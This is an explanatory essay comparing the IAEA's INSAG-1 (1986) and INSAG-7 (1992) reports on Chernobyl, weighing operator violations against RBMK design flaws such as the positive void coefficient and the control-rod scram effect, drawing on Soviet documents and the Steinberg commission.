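# Operator error or reactor design: the IAEA's two reports on the causes of Chernobyl, INSAG-1 (1986) and INSAG-7 (1992)

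## The reactor, the test and the explosion of 26 April 1986

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, about 100 km north of Kiev in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. The same expert body wrote two reports for the IAEA on the causes. The *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-1, 1986) treated the operators' errors and breaches of procedure as the main factors. *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992) attributed much of the accident instead to the reactor's design and to the organisations behind the reactor.

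The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which wrote both reports, is a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA is the intergovernmental organisation that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and publishes safety standards for it. Both reports rely mainly on Soviet evidence. INSAG-1 used the account that Soviet experts gave at a meeting in Vienna in 1986. INSAG-7 also used two newer Soviet studies, which it includes as annexes. The account below is based on the chronology in Annex I, which was written by a commission that the Soviet nuclear regulator set up in February 1990 under Nikolai Steinberg.

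Two institutes were responsible for the reactor type. NIKIET, the Scientific Research and Design Institute for Power Technology, was the Chief Design Engineer and designed the reactor. The Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy was the Scientific Manager, in charge of the physics. Neither institute ran the power stations, which belonged to the Ministry of Power.

### Steam, xenon and control rods

Unit 4 at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which about 1,660 vertical tubes, each holding uranium fuel, pass through a stack of graphite 7 m high and nearly 12 m across. Pumps push water up the tubes, the water boils, and the steam drives two turbines. At full power the reactor produced 3,200 megawatts (MW) of heat, from which the turbines made 1,000 MW of electricity. All power levels below refer to heat. The design appealed because Soviet industry could build large reactors quickly from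 familiar components and operators could change fuel without shutting down, according to *The Accident and the Safety of RBMK-Reactors* (1996) by the German reactor-safety organisation GRS.

Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from steady. At zero, each generation of neutrons replaces the one before and power stays level; above zero power rises, and below zero it falls. How fast it rises depends on the delayed neutrons, the well under one per cent that emerge up to a minute or so after a nucleus splits, as the fragments decay. The rest, called prompt neutrons, emerge at once. The delayed fraction, written β, also serves as a unit of reactivity. Between zero and +1β, the chain reaction cannot grow without the delayed neutrons, so power rises slowly enough for control rods to follow. Above +1β, it can grow on prompt neutrons alone, and power can multiply many times over within a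 second, too fast for control rods to respond.

In an RBMK, steam increased reactivity. Neutrons must be slowed to split more uranium, and graphite did most of the slowing. The water in the tubes mainly carried off heat, but it also absorbed some neutrons. When the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons while the graphite kept slowing them, so more were left to cause fission. In a reactor that relies on water to slow its neutrons, by contrast, boiling tends to damp the reaction. Engineers call steam bubbles "voids", and the change in reactivity for a given change in steam content is the void coefficient.

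The effect of steam on reactivity depended on what else was in the core. A new RBMK had about 240 fixed absorbers among the fuel, and in that state steam lowered reactivity. Operators removed the absorbers as the fuel burned up, and by April 1986 Unit 4 had one left. According to post-accident calculations cited in INSAG-7, turning all the water to steam would lower reactivity by 2β in a fresh core but raise it by 4 to 5β in a core under routine refuelling, several times the amount at which control is lost. Withdrawing control rods increased the reactivity that steam added, because water then accounted for a larger share of the remaining absorption.

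A rise in power heated the fuel as well as producing more steam. Hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons, which lowers reactivity. The power coefficient combines all such effects, and a small rise in power dies away if the coefficient is negative but reinforces itself if it is positive. INSAG-1 reported that in normal conditions the coefficient was negative at full power and became positive below about 20 per cent of full power, or roughly 640 MW. The reactor was running at 200 MW at the time of the accident.

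Few control rods were in the core that night because of xenon-135, an extremely strong absorber of neutrons. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135 over some hours. In steady running, neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as it forms. After a cut in power, iodine keeps decaying at nearly the old rate, but fewer neutrons are present to destroy the xenon, so it accumulates for several hours before its own decay reduces it. To hold power steady in the meantime, operators have to pull out control rods.

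The operating reactivity margin (ORM) is the reactivity that would be added by withdrawing every control rod from the core, divided by the worth of one standard rod. It can differ from the number of rods in the core. The Steinberg commission gave the example of about 100 rods, each lowered 1.4 m, which together gave an ORM of roughly 30. The unit had 211 rods. Its procedures called for an ORM of 26 to 30 at full power, required the chief engineer's permission to go lower, and required an immediate shutdown at 15.

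No gauge on the control desk displayed the ORM. A computer about 50 m away calculated it from readings at some 4,000 points, and INSAG-7 says that collecting and processing them took 10 to 15 minutes. An operator who could not wait had to read the rod positions one by one, correct each for the uneven scale of its instrument, and add them up. The system suited steady running, where the margin drifts over hours, but when rods were moving constantly, its result was out of date by the time it appeared.

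### The purpose of the test

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because the fission products in its fuel keep giving off heat. If a station loses outside power, the cooling pumps depend on diesel generators, which take time to start. The test was to find out whether a turbine, still spinning after its steam was cut off, could power the pumps until the generators took over. INSAG-1 put this delay at 40 to 50 seconds.

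The idea came from NIKIET and was part of the station's defence against a major pipe break combined with a loss of power. Nobody had shown that it worked. Staff tried it on Unit 3 in 1982 and found that the generator could not supply enough power for long enough. Further trials followed in 1984 and 1985 with modified equipment. Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without a trial of its own. A maintenance shutdown due on 25 April 1986 was an opportunity to run one with a new voltage regulator.

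The plan was to reduce the reactor's power to between 700 and 1,000 MW and disconnect the emergency core cooling system (ECCS) so that it would not flood the circuit by accident. Four of the eight main pumps would draw power from turbogenerator No. 8 and the other four from the grid. Staff would then shut off the steam to the turbine and see how much power its generator could still deliver.

The test's planners regarded it as an electrical matter with no bearing on nuclear safety, and electrical specialists directed it. The Steinberg commission disagreed, because the test altered the power supply to essential pumps and interfered with protection systems. The commission saw nothing wrong with the basic idea of the test, but thought the planners knew too little about how an RBMK would behave under the conditions the test would create.

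### From the first power cut to the explosion

Operators began to lower the power at 01:06 on 25 April, with the ORM at 31. By 03:47 the reactor was at 1,600 MW, half its full output, and xenon was building up. At 07:10 the computer gave an ORM of 13.2. The engineer on duty noted in the log that the program had left out twelve automatic rods, so the figure was probably too low.

At 13:05 staff disconnected the first of the two turbogenerators, and at 14:00 the ECCS. Then the grid controller in Kiev asked them to postpone the test. The reactor stayed at half power, with its emergency cooling disconnected, for another nine hours. The delay helped with xenon, and the ORM was back to 16.8 by 15:20 and to 26 by 23:10, when the power reduction resumed. But it also pushed the test into the night. David Mosey, in a book extract in Nuclear Engineering International, pointed out that the shift changed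 at midnight, so a fresh crew, rather than the one originally assigned to the test, carried out the decisive steps.

At 00:05 on 26 April the reactor was at 720 MW, within the planned range, and its power was still falling. At 00:28, at about 500 MW, the operator switched from the automatic controllers that regulate separate regions of the core to those that regulate the whole core. During the switch the power collapsed to about 30 MW, and the neutron recorder read zero for about five minutes. INSAG blamed an operator error in 1986, but the Steinberg commission could not determine the cause.

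The crew then raised the power again by withdrawing rods. It reached 200 MW by about 01:00 but rose no further, because xenon was accumulating again, the graphite had cooled, and there was little steam in the core to add reactivity. The crew decided to run the test at 200 MW.

At 00:43 staff blocked the signal that would have shut the reactor down on the loss of both turbogenerators. At 01:03 and 01:07 they started the seventh and eighth main pumps, as the test programme required. With so much water passing through a reactor at 6 per cent of full power, almost no steam remained in the core, which lowered reactivity, and more rods had to be withdrawn to compensate. Around 01:09 the flow of cooler feedwater into the circuit dropped sharply. The water at the pump inlets warmed to between 281 and 283 °C, and by the start of the test the water entering the core was only about 3 °C below boiling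 point. A small disturbance could now produce a great deal of steam, which would raise reactivity strongly.

At 01:22:30 the computer recorded the state of the reactor on magnetic tape. After the accident, specialists at the Smolensk power station calculated from that tape that the ORM had been about 8. A second Soviet group, whose study forms Annex II, put it at 6 to 8. According to the Steinberg commission, nobody in the control room had the figure at the time.

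The test began at 01:23:04, when staff closed the valves that fed steam to turbogenerator No. 8. The four pumps it powered started to slow, and over the next 35 seconds the total flow of water through the core fell by 10 to 15 per cent. At 01:23:40 the engineer at the reactor controls pressed the EPS-5 button, which orders an emergency shutdown (a scram) by driving the rods into the core. The Steinberg commission could not establish why he pressed it.

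Three seconds later, at 01:23:43, alarms went off because power was too high, at more than 530 MW, and rising too fast. At 01:23:47 pressure jumped in the drums that separate steam from water, and the flow from the four pumps not involved in the test fell by 40 per cent. At 01:23:49 a signal showed high pressure in the space around the graphite, indicating a burst fuel channel. The log entry for 01:24 records "severe shocks" and rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom. The rods needed 18 seconds to insert fully and had travelled about half the distance.

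The surge broke up part of the fuel, and hot fragments turned the surrounding water to steam almost instantly. The pressure lifted the reactor's cover plate, which weighed about 2,000 tonnes according to INSAG-7, and the rising plate tore apart every remaining channel. Witnesses heard two explosions. Soviet calculations in 1986 put peak power at about 100 times full power, and Mosey cited estimates from 140 to 400 times. These figures all come from models because no instrument recorded the peak.

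The plant's instruments were poorly suited to events this fast. The chart recorders' paper moved at no more than 240 mm an hour, so the three seconds between the button and the alarms take up at most a fifth of a millimetre. The main diagnostic program could log some signals every second, but it did not record power or reactivity, and it had stopped and restarted three times in the last hour. Only the electrical measurements, taken for the test with a special oscilloscope, were both fast and accurate.

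INSAG-1 describes a slow rise in power beginning at 01:23:31, but it warned that much of its information from 01:19 onwards came from Soviet calculations. The Steinberg commission held that power did not increase during the rundown, relying on a recorded signal which showed that the automatic rods were not moving in to restrain it. That signal ended at 01:23:30, so a modest rise in the last ten seconds before the scram is hard to exclude, although no power alarm sounded until after the scram had begun.

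The cause of the surge is disputed. In 1986 the Soviet experts argued that steam set it off as the pumps slowed, in a reactor that its crew had brought into a forbidden state. The scram itself may instead have started the surge through the positive scram effect, a brief rise in reactivity that RBMK rods could cause as they entered the core. In 1992 INSAG thought that both had probably contributed and that the rods had probably been decisive, but it acknowledged that nobody knew for certain.

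## The 1986 account: the operators broke the rules

The Soviet Union first explained the accident to foreign specialists at an IAEA meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August 1986. More than 500 experts from 62 countries attended. John Gittus of the UK Atomic Energy Authority wrote in *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) that the audience was spread over two rooms and that many television crews were present for the first speech. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, told delegates that they would not have to endorse any resolutions. INSAG and the IAEA's staff would write a factual report in the week after the meeting.

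Valery Legasov, a chemist, led the Soviet delegation. He was first deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, which was the Scientific Manager of the RBMK. The delegation based its case on a working document, the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986). Legasov and 22 other specialists compiled it, using material from the two institutes responsible for the reactor, the Kurchatov Institute and NIKIET, and from a dozen other organisations.

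### The Soviet argument

The committee started from the claim that the reactor was safe as long as its staff kept to the rules. The designers knew that steam could raise reactivity and had allowed for it. Each rod moved slowly, at 0.4 m a second, but there were so many that in an emergency they would together reduce reactivity by 1β every second. The committee considered that rate enough to offset any rise.

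This protection depended on having enough rods partly inserted when the scram began, so the rules set a minimum ORM. The committee gave the minimum as 30 rods. But it also said the 6 to 8 rods calculated for the last minute before the test were no more than half the permitted minimum, which fits the shutdown limit of 15 better. Legasov told the meeting that the designers had left this shutdown to the operators because they thought people were less likely to fail at it than an automatic device.

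The committee then argued that the crew had broken the rules and that each violation had removed a layer of protection. It listed six violations, with a motive and a consequence for each.

| Alleged violation | Motive | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Letting the ORM fall far below the permitted value | To overcome the xenon build-up | The scram became ineffective |
| Letting power fall well below the level planned for the test | None: an operator's error while switching off the local automatic control | The reactor became hard to control |
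| Running all eight main pumps, some above their permitted flow | To meet the requirements of the test | The cooling water came close to boiling |
| Blocking the shutdown signal from the two turbogenerators | To be able to repeat the test | The reactor could no longer shut down automatically when the test began |
| Blocking the shutdown signals for water level and steam pressure in the drums | To carry on with the test although the reactor was unstable | Protection based on these measurements was lost |
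| Disconnecting the ECCS | To prevent it from starting by mistake during the test | Staff lost a means of limiting the accident |

The low ORM mattered most to the physical explanation. As the pumps slowed, more steam formed in the core. At such low power, a small rise in power produced far more additional steam than it would have at full power, and that steam raised the power further. The committee believed that this rise prompted the crew to press the scram button. By then nearly all the rods were at the top of the core, too far out to stop the rise.

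The committee also claimed that at 01:22:30 the operator saw from a printout that the reactivity margin required an immediate shutdown, and that the crew went ahead anyway. The Steinberg commission later found that nobody in the control room had the figure.

The committee said the designers had provided no protection against staff deliberately disabling safety systems while also breaking the operating rules, because they thought this combination impossible. It concluded that the prime cause of the accident was "an extremely improbable combination of violations of ..." by the staff.

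The argument is strong. RBMK reactors had accumulated more than 100 years of operation, and Unit 4 had one of the best records. The crew also had several opportunities to stop. If they had shut the reactor down when the power collapsed at 00:28, instead of pulling out rods to raise it again, there would have been no test at 200 MW and no explosion an hour later. The argument doesn't depend on every item in the table, since the low power and the withdrawn rods account for most of the danger.

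The weakest part of the 1986 account is its claim that such a combination of mistakes was improbable, because the six mistakes were connected. The committee itself traced four of them to the test, and wrote that the staff's chief motive was to finish it as quickly as possible. The low operating reactivity margin (ORM) resulted largely from the crew's effort to restore power after it fell. Once they decided to go ahead at low power, several of the other steps became likely. A designer could have foreseen that people under pressure to complete a test would bypass whatever threatened to interrupt it.

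The evidence for the physical sequence was also weaker than the presentation suggested. The committee reconstructed the last minutes with a computer model and called the model's agreement with the recorded data highly satisfactory. INSAG-7 later described those data as sparse and inaccurate.

### What the Soviet side conceded

The delegation acknowledged that the RBMK had shortcomings. The State Committee listed among them a possible positive void coefficient and a power distribution so sensitive to disturbance that it needed a complicated control system. It also acknowledged that the accident became a catastrophe because steam could add so much reactivity in the state the crew had put the reactor in. Soviet speakers in Vienna went a little further and said the designers had made a psychological mistake by not foreseeing that operators might switch off the protection and ignore the rules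 on control rods.

The committee also blamed the people who had planned the test. It wrote that their programme was poor and lacked the necessary approval. They had written the safety section as a formality, telling staff to follow the plant's instructions in an emergency.

INSAG-1 came closest to disclosing a defect in the control rods in its list of repairs. Soviet engineers were to reset the rods in every RBMK so that even at their highest position they reached 1.2 m into the core. The committee said this would make the scram act faster and prevent the chain reaction from continuing to strengthen in the lower part of the core as rods moved down from the top. The second reason describes the positive scram effect, but the committee did not explain how the rods caused it or suggest that it had played any part at Unit 4. Soviet specialists had known of the effect since 1983.

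Other repairs also suggested that the design was at fault. Operators would keep 70 to 80 rods in the core, and later the reactors would receive more fixed absorbers and more highly enriched fuel, so that steam could no longer add more than 1β of reactivity. A new system would calculate the ORM automatically and issue a shutdown signal if it fell too low. The committee admitted that these measures would make the stations somewhat less economical. The measures show that protection against the crew's actions was technically possible and that the RBMK had lacked it. They do not prove that the design caused the accident, since a sensible owner might add protection against misuse to a sound machine.

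### What INSAG made of it

INSAG wrote its report between 30 August and 5 September, with Soviet experts available to answer questions, and accepted most of what it had heard. The report described the operators' conduct as a "series of wilful violations" and attributed it to an urge to complete the test and to overconfidence after years of trouble-free operation. It concluded that the crew had caused the accident and that features of the reactor had "compounded and amplified" their errors.

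The first contributing factor INSAG-1 listed was that the crew had disabled the automatic shutdown signals. It said that if the crew had left them on, the emergency rods would have ended the power surge "regardless of all other circumstances". This is true only if the rods reduce reactivity from the moment they start to move. If they can raise it first, an earlier shutdown might have caused the same explosion.

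INSAG judged that one item on the Soviet list, the disconnection of the ECCS, had played no part in the accident up to the destruction of the core, and treated it as a sign of the staff's attitude to rules. It also criticised the design more directly than the Soviet side had. It held that a reactor in which steam adds reactivity could be operated safely only with a shutdown system fast and strong enough to overcome the effect. The RBMK's designers had trusted operators more than automatic circuits, whereas in modern reactors the automatic system overrides the operator when safety is seriously threatened.

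INSAG did not notice the hint about the rods. INSAG-1 reported the plan to keep every rod at least 1.2 m inside the core, but explained it as a way to preserve the reactivity margin and reduce the void coefficient, and left out the Soviet remark about the lower part of the core. In 1992 INSAG wrote that its first report would certainly have been different if the Soviet side had revealed these features of the rods in Vienna.

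The first general lesson in INSAG-1 is that designers should make nuclear plants as invulnerable as possible to operator error, and even to deliberate violation of safety procedures. This is hard to reconcile with the report's verdict on the crew, because by that standard a plant that explodes when its operators break the rules has a design fault, however badly they behaved.

INSAG-1 also concluded that a senior member of the operating staff should have complete authority over safety and responsibility for it. Formal procedures needed proper review and approval, and management had to supplement them with a "nuclear safety culture", a term INSAG coined for a process of reinforcement to use alongside discipline. In 1986 the term referred mainly to the people who ran the plant.

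INSAG-1 called its conclusions provisional and said it would be "surprising indeed" if the report proved correct in every detail. It also said that INSAG had a plausible explanation and had not looked for others. INSAG-7 repeated this and admitted that INSAG had lacked the evidence to examine whether the rules the operators had supposedly broken, or the reactor's protection system, suited the reactor. INSAG had therefore called the crew's actions violations largely on the word of the Soviet delegation.

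### What Moscow had heard before Vienna

Soviet experts had been arguing about the causes since the first week after the accident. The Steinberg commission reconstructed the dispute in Annex I of INSAG-7. On 1 May 1986 V. P. Volkov, head of the Kurchatov Institute's RBMK safety group, wrote to the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov. Volkov blamed the design of the core and a poor understanding of its physics, not the operators. He thought the scram had set off the power surge, because the control rods were defective and the void coefficient was large and positive. On 9 May he wrote to the country's leaders.

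The first official explanation, dated 5 May, came from a commission under Aleksandr Meshkov, first deputy head of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the Soviet nuclear industry and had been responsible for the RBMK's design. The commission thought that the flow of cooling water had broken down and the fuel channels had filled with steam. By the end of May, the pumps' designers and two other institutes had found no support for this. The pumps had come closest to failing at 01:23:00, about 40 seconds before the power surge, and even then had a sufficient margin.

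Also at the end of May, eight experts from the Ministry of Power added their own findings to the official investigation report. They blamed the "fundamentally faulty design" of the control rods, the positive void and power coefficients, and the failure to warn staff that a low ORM was dangerous. Their ministry ran the station and had reason to blame the reactor's designers, but the experts also held the station's staff responsible for breaching the ORM limit.

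The Interdepartmental Science and Technology Council decided which version would prevail at two meetings, on 2 and 17 June. Aleksandrov chaired both, although his own institute was responsible for the reactor's physics. According to the Steinberg commission, the council gave too little attention to calculations that pointed to the design, and blamed the accident solely on staff errors. The commission held that these decisions led to the one-sided account in Vienna.

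The dispute then reached the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body. Excerpts survive from *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), the top-secret working notes of its meeting on 3 July. Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister, presented the findings of the government commission he led. He said that gross violations by the staff and serious flaws in the reactor had caused the accident, but that the two causes were "not equivalent" and the staff's mistakes were the key one.

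Shcherbina was nevertheless much harsher about the reactor than the delegation would be in Vienna. He said that the void coefficient had turned out to be twice what the design projected, and that the operators had no continuous reading of the rods in the core. He also said that the control rods could make the coefficient's effect worse as they began to enter the core, a slightly garbled account of the positive scram effect. He called RBMK reactors potentially dangerous, proposed that the country start no more of them, and reported his experts' warning that an international inspection would leave the reactor "ostracized". He named the designers and their ministry among those responsible.

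In the discussion that followed, Viktor Bryukhanov, the station's former director, told the Politburo that he had not known why there was a limit of 15 rods. If he did not know, the crew can hardly have knowingly ignored the danger. Meshkov insisted that the reactor was safe if people followed the rules, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, accused him of shifting all the blame to those who ran the station. Legasov said that the RBMK fell short of Soviet and international requirements and that its weak spot had been known for 15 years, but that it was not a bad machine. He accepted part of the blame himself.

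Savranskaya (2020) published these notes in English in *Top Secret Chernobyl*, for the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington. She concluded that the leadership knew by July 1986 that both the design and the staff were at fault. The notes support this, but they also show that the Soviet authorities did not invent the operators' guilt for a foreign audience. Shcherbina's commission had agreed unanimously on its ranking of the causes and presented it in secret. In Vienna, the delegation withheld much of the case against the reactor.

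The omission was not due to ignorance, since Legasov had attended the Politburo meeting at which Shcherbina described the flaw in the rods. Armen Abagyan and V. S. Konviz, two of the eight experts from the Ministry of Power, were also among the 23 compilers of the document for Vienna.

In July 1987 a Soviet court followed the official version and convicted five members of the station's staff and an inspector from the state nuclear regulator. It gave ten-year sentences to Bryukhanov, to the chief engineer, Nikolai Fomin, and to Fomin's deputy, Anatoly Dyatlov, who had directed the test.

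### Legasov's recordings

Legasov died in April 1988, leaving recollections of the accident on cassette tapes. The party newspaper Pravda printed part of them on 20 May. English readers have had to rely on unofficial versions. One, *About the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant*, is a blogger's machine translation of a Russian web text said to be Pravda's abridged transcript of five tapes. Another, a volunteer translation on a different blog, includes the first side of the fifth tape, on which Legasov talks to the Belarusian writer Ales Adamovich.

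The conversation is undated, but Legasov mentions having wasted a year after the accident trying to speed up the control rods, which places it in about 1987 or early 1988. The translation marks two passages as erased and many of Adamovich's questions as unintelligible. It is a reasonable guide to Legasov's opinions but unreliable for figures. He puts the rods' descent at five or six seconds, whereas INSAG reported 18, and dates a Politburo discussion of the accident to 14 July, whereas the surviving notes are from 3 July. The errors could be his or the translator's.

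He first complains that the RBMK's protection system was five or six times too slow, because such a system must act faster than the danger grows. He had proposed a system that used gas instead of mechanical rods, but his colleagues had put it off. He still did not consider the reactors reliable.

Legasov gives even more weight to the lack of a containment, a strong sealed building that holds in radioactive material if a reactor fails. By his count, 14 RBMKs and 14 reactors of the other main Soviet type had none. He says Soviet designers began to provide them only after Finland refused to buy a reactor without one. A containment limits the consequences of an accident and does not stop a power surge, but Legasov links the lack of one to the accident's causes, arguing that nobody would have built the RBMK if Soviet policy had required containments.

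Legasov traces both failings to the way the state managed the industry. He says planners and the Ministry of Energy wanted cheaper stations. Aleksandrov resisted at first, then agreed to do without containments on condition that everyone rigorously followed the rules. By Legasov's account, specialists who objected to the cost-cutting risked their bonuses and careers, and one ministry controlled all the designers, so no rival institution could challenge them. He adds that the industry had carried over habits from military reactors, which were few and closely inspected, to civilian stations that lacked even training simulators.

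He says little about the operators in this conversation, and he neither repeats nor withdraws the list of violations from Vienna. He describes Bryukhanov as too shocked after the accident to say a sensible word. He objects that the rods were too slow, but does not mention that they could raise reactivity as they entered the core.

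## The Steinberg commission's case against the design

Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl, oversaw the restart of the station's surviving reactors before he joined the Soviet nuclear regulator. In 1989, as he recalled in an interview with Nuclear Engineering International, he told the regulator's chairman, Vadim Malyshev, that he and his colleagues had information contradicting the Soviet report to the Vienna meeting. An inspector at the regulator, Aleksandr Yadrikhinsky, had also identified the defect in the control rods and concluded that the designers had broken the safety rules. Malyshev agreed to an investigation but warned that it could have serious political consequences and said it must use only verified information. An order of 27 February 1990 set up a six-member commission under Steinberg, which reported in 1991.

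NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute refused to hand over the reactor's recorded instrument data, and the commission could not get the operating logs from them either. It obtained both from other sources. The deputy chairman of the Soviet Supreme Court let commission members copy evidence from the criminal case. These papers were radioactively contaminated, and the court kept them in a separate room. The commission also had the contents of Unit 4's computer tapes, which specialists at Smolensk had deciphered.

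The commission had no computer model of the accident and relied on other institutes' calculations. Much of Steinberg's physical evidence came from the designers' side, although he was from the operating side of the industry and might have been expected to favour the crew. He credited specialists in the Ministry of Medium Machine Building with most of the critical studies.

Psychologists had examined the station's staff and found them comparable to those at other Soviet plants. The commission therefore doubted that anything unusual about the staff explained the accident, and asked whether the reactor had met the Soviet safety rules in force when the authorities approved its design.

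### The positive scram effect

Most RBMK control rods had a graphite section about 4.5 m long, called a displacer, hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. The rods moved in channels full of cooling water, which also absorbs neutrons. Without the displacer, water would have filled the space under a rising rod and cancelled part of the reactivity gained by raising it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the displacer made each rod more effective.

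The flaw lay in the control rods' dimensions, which INSAG-7 gives. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite displacer sat in the middle of the 7 m core, with 1.25 m of water at each end. In a scram, the absorber entered the core from the top and lowered reactivity there. At the same time, the displacer moved down and replaced the water beneath it with graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons, so reactivity at the bottom of the core rose. At 0.4 m a second, the displacer took about three seconds to push out all the water below it.

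The overall result depended on where in the core the neutrons were. That night they were concentrated near the top and the bottom, with the most xenon in between, and the two halves of the core behaved almost like separate reactors. The absorbers entering at the top shifted the power downwards, towards the region where graphite was adding reactivity. The commission called this the "rocker" effect. It also cited calculations that a layer of RBMK core between 0.7 and 2 m high, depending on its state, could sustain a chain reaction by itself. The bottom of the reactor could therefore run away while the top was shutting down.

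A rod that started 1.2 m down did not have this effect. Almost no water remained under its displacer, and its absorber was far enough into the core that a small movement lowered reactivity. The danger therefore grew with the number of fully raised rods, and the ORM was a rough guide to it.

Post-accident calculations cited by the commission show how much the margin mattered:

- With an ORM of about 30, a scram lowered reactivity strongly.
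- With an ORM of about 15, it lowered reactivity by less than 1β in the first six seconds.
- With an ORM of 7, it raised reactivity for the first eight seconds.

Full insertion took 18 seconds because the rods fitted closely in their channels and had to push through the water. The Soviet delegation had told the Vienna meeting that the rods removed 1β of reactivity every second.

The result for an ORM of 15 reflects especially badly on the designers, because the rules required an immediate shutdown at that level. A crew that obeyed would have relied on a scram that did little for six seconds. The commission also described how a reactor could reach a similar state without staff error. If an automatic system cut the power from full load to 200–300 MW when the ORM was 26, xenon could bring the ORM below 15 within about an hour. Shutting the reactor down then could have had the same result as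 on 26 April.

The operating procedures treated the ORM as a means of keeping power evenly distributed and did not mention that the scram depended on it.

### The designers' calculations and the safety rules

The designers also underestimated how much steam could raise reactivity. The worst accident they planned for was a break in a large pipe that drained the core of water. They calculated that reactivity would rise to +2β as the water boiled away and then fall below zero, so the reactor would shut down even without the control rods. They therefore did not examine how to shut it down after a leak. Calculations in 1980, 1985 and 1987 showed reactivity rising to about +5β instead, enough for the chain reaction to run out of control.

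Measurements had shown the problem earlier. At Leningrad Unit 1, the first large RBMK, which started up in 1973, the effect of steam was −0.22β with 211 fixed absorbers in the core. It rose to +5.1β as the fuel burned up and the number of absorbers fell to 32. Two units at Chernobyl gave similar results. At about +5β, an uneven power distribution could develop in three minutes, which made the reactor hard to control. In 1976 the authorities decided to use richer fuel and install local automatic controls, but as the new fuel burned up, the effect again approached +5β.

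All these measurements came from reactors running above half power. The commission found no calculations or measurements of the void coefficient at lower power, although the accident began at 6 per cent power. It attributed the poor analysis partly to outdated Soviet computers, and the high coefficient to a wish to get more energy from each load of fuel.

The commission compared the design with regulations issued in 1973 and 1974. These came after NIKIET's 1967 technical design for the RBMK, but a resolution of July 1975 required the designers of Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4 to observe them. The second Soviet group, which included the directors of NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute, wrote in Annex II that Unit 4 followed the codes of the late 1960s and early 1970s, but it did not answer the commission article by article.

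The clearest breach concerned the emergency protection system. The rules required it to stop the chain reaction automatically, quickly and reliably, including when someone pressed the emergency button. In some states of the RBMK, pressing the button sped up the reaction instead.

The rule on the power coefficient was less strict. It was "desirable" that the coefficient never be positive, but if it could become positive, the designers had to guarantee and explicitly prove the reactor's safety. The RBMK's positive coefficient was therefore not a breach in itself, but the commission objected that the designers had never supplied this proof.

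Another rule required alarms when the reactor approached or reached the point at which its emergency protection should act. The Soviet delegation had treated the low ORM as the crew's main error, yet when the ORM fell too low, no alarm sounded and the reactor did not shut down automatically. If the designers had argued that the ORM was not one of the quantities that triggered the protection system, they would have been admitting that they had left a vital safety limit entirely to the staff.

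Designers could depart from the rules if they listed each departure and the regulator authorised it. The safety report for Units 3 and 4 listed none of the design's departures, so nobody worked out how to compensate for them. Three state bodies approved the report in 1975. One of these, the committee for nuclear safety, belonged until 1984 to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the designers' own ministry.

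The commission also traced how the control rods had changed. A 1965 draft provided 212 rods, including 68 for emergency protection, and their absorbers were as long as the core was high. The final design had shorter absorbers and only 21 emergency rods, or 24 in later units. In 1968 two ministries approved a gas-cooled reactor for Chernobyl. They switched to the RBMK the following year because its equipment was easier to obtain, although the design studies had rated it the worst of three options on engineering and economic grounds.

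### Warnings before 1986

An accident at Leningrad Unit 1 on 30 November 1975 damaged the reactor and released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. The Steinberg commission did not believe this explanation, because a ministry commission had responded to the accident in May 1976 by calling for more work on the effect of steam and on the adequacy of the scram. The Kurchatov Institute wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. GRS later described the accident as a local surge in reactivity and a forerunner of Chernobyl.

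The staff at Leningrad had also been running the reactor with an ORM well below 15. The accident could therefore have taught operators why the limit mattered, but those in charge of other RBMKs never learned what had really caused it. A NIKIET study in 1980 found that lowering the ORM made nearly all the reactivity coefficients more positive, and that power could become very uneven when the reactor ran at low power.

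In 1982 fuel failed at Chernobyl Unit 1. INSAG-7 treats this failure and the Leningrad accident as evidence of major weaknesses in the reactors and in how they were run, and says the two events led to very limited changes at most.

Start-up tests in November and December 1983 revealed the rod defect at Ignalina Unit 1 in Lithuania and at Chernobyl Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned that a scram after a reduction to half power might add reactivity, and that a fuller analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods and, in the meantime, limiting how many could be fully withdrawn.

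In February 1984, NIKIET wrote to other organisations and to the RBMK stations, proposing that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and keep the others at least 0.5 m inside the core. Neither this limit nor the redesign was implemented before the accident. According to INSAG-7, there was apparently a widespread view that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise.

The limit might not have been enough. The commission calculated that it would have allowed an ORM of only 3 to 5, well below the existing minimum of 15. GRS reported estimates from 1983 that a scram could at first add reactivity if power was highest near the bottom of the core and 130 to 160 rods were fully withdrawn, depending on the type of plant. But operators would have learned from even an inadequate limit, if it was explained, that fully withdrawn rods could make a scram dangerous.

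It is uncertain how well the designers understood the danger, and the commission contradicted itself on this. It wrote that they had not calculated the possible consequences and did not see that the defects could lead to disaster. Elsewhere it said that they realised the full extent of the danger, and accused them of failing to tell the operators. The letters of 1983 and 1984 prove that the designers knew a scram could add reactivity, but not that they expected it to destroy a reactor.

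### The repairs

The main repairs were announced less than a month and a half after the accident. The commission considered them incompatible with an official account that blamed only the staff. The table compares the reactor before and after the repairs, using figures from INSAG-7 and, for the last row, Russian measurements reported by GRS.

| Feature | April 1986 | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|
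| Fixed absorbers in the core | 1 in Unit 4 | 80–90 |
| ORM in steady running | 26–30 | 43–48 |
| ORM requiring shutdown | 15 | 30 |
| Time to insert the rods fully | 18 seconds | 12 seconds, with 24 fast rods taking under 2.5 seconds |
| Uranium-235 in fresh fuel | 2.0% | 2.4% |
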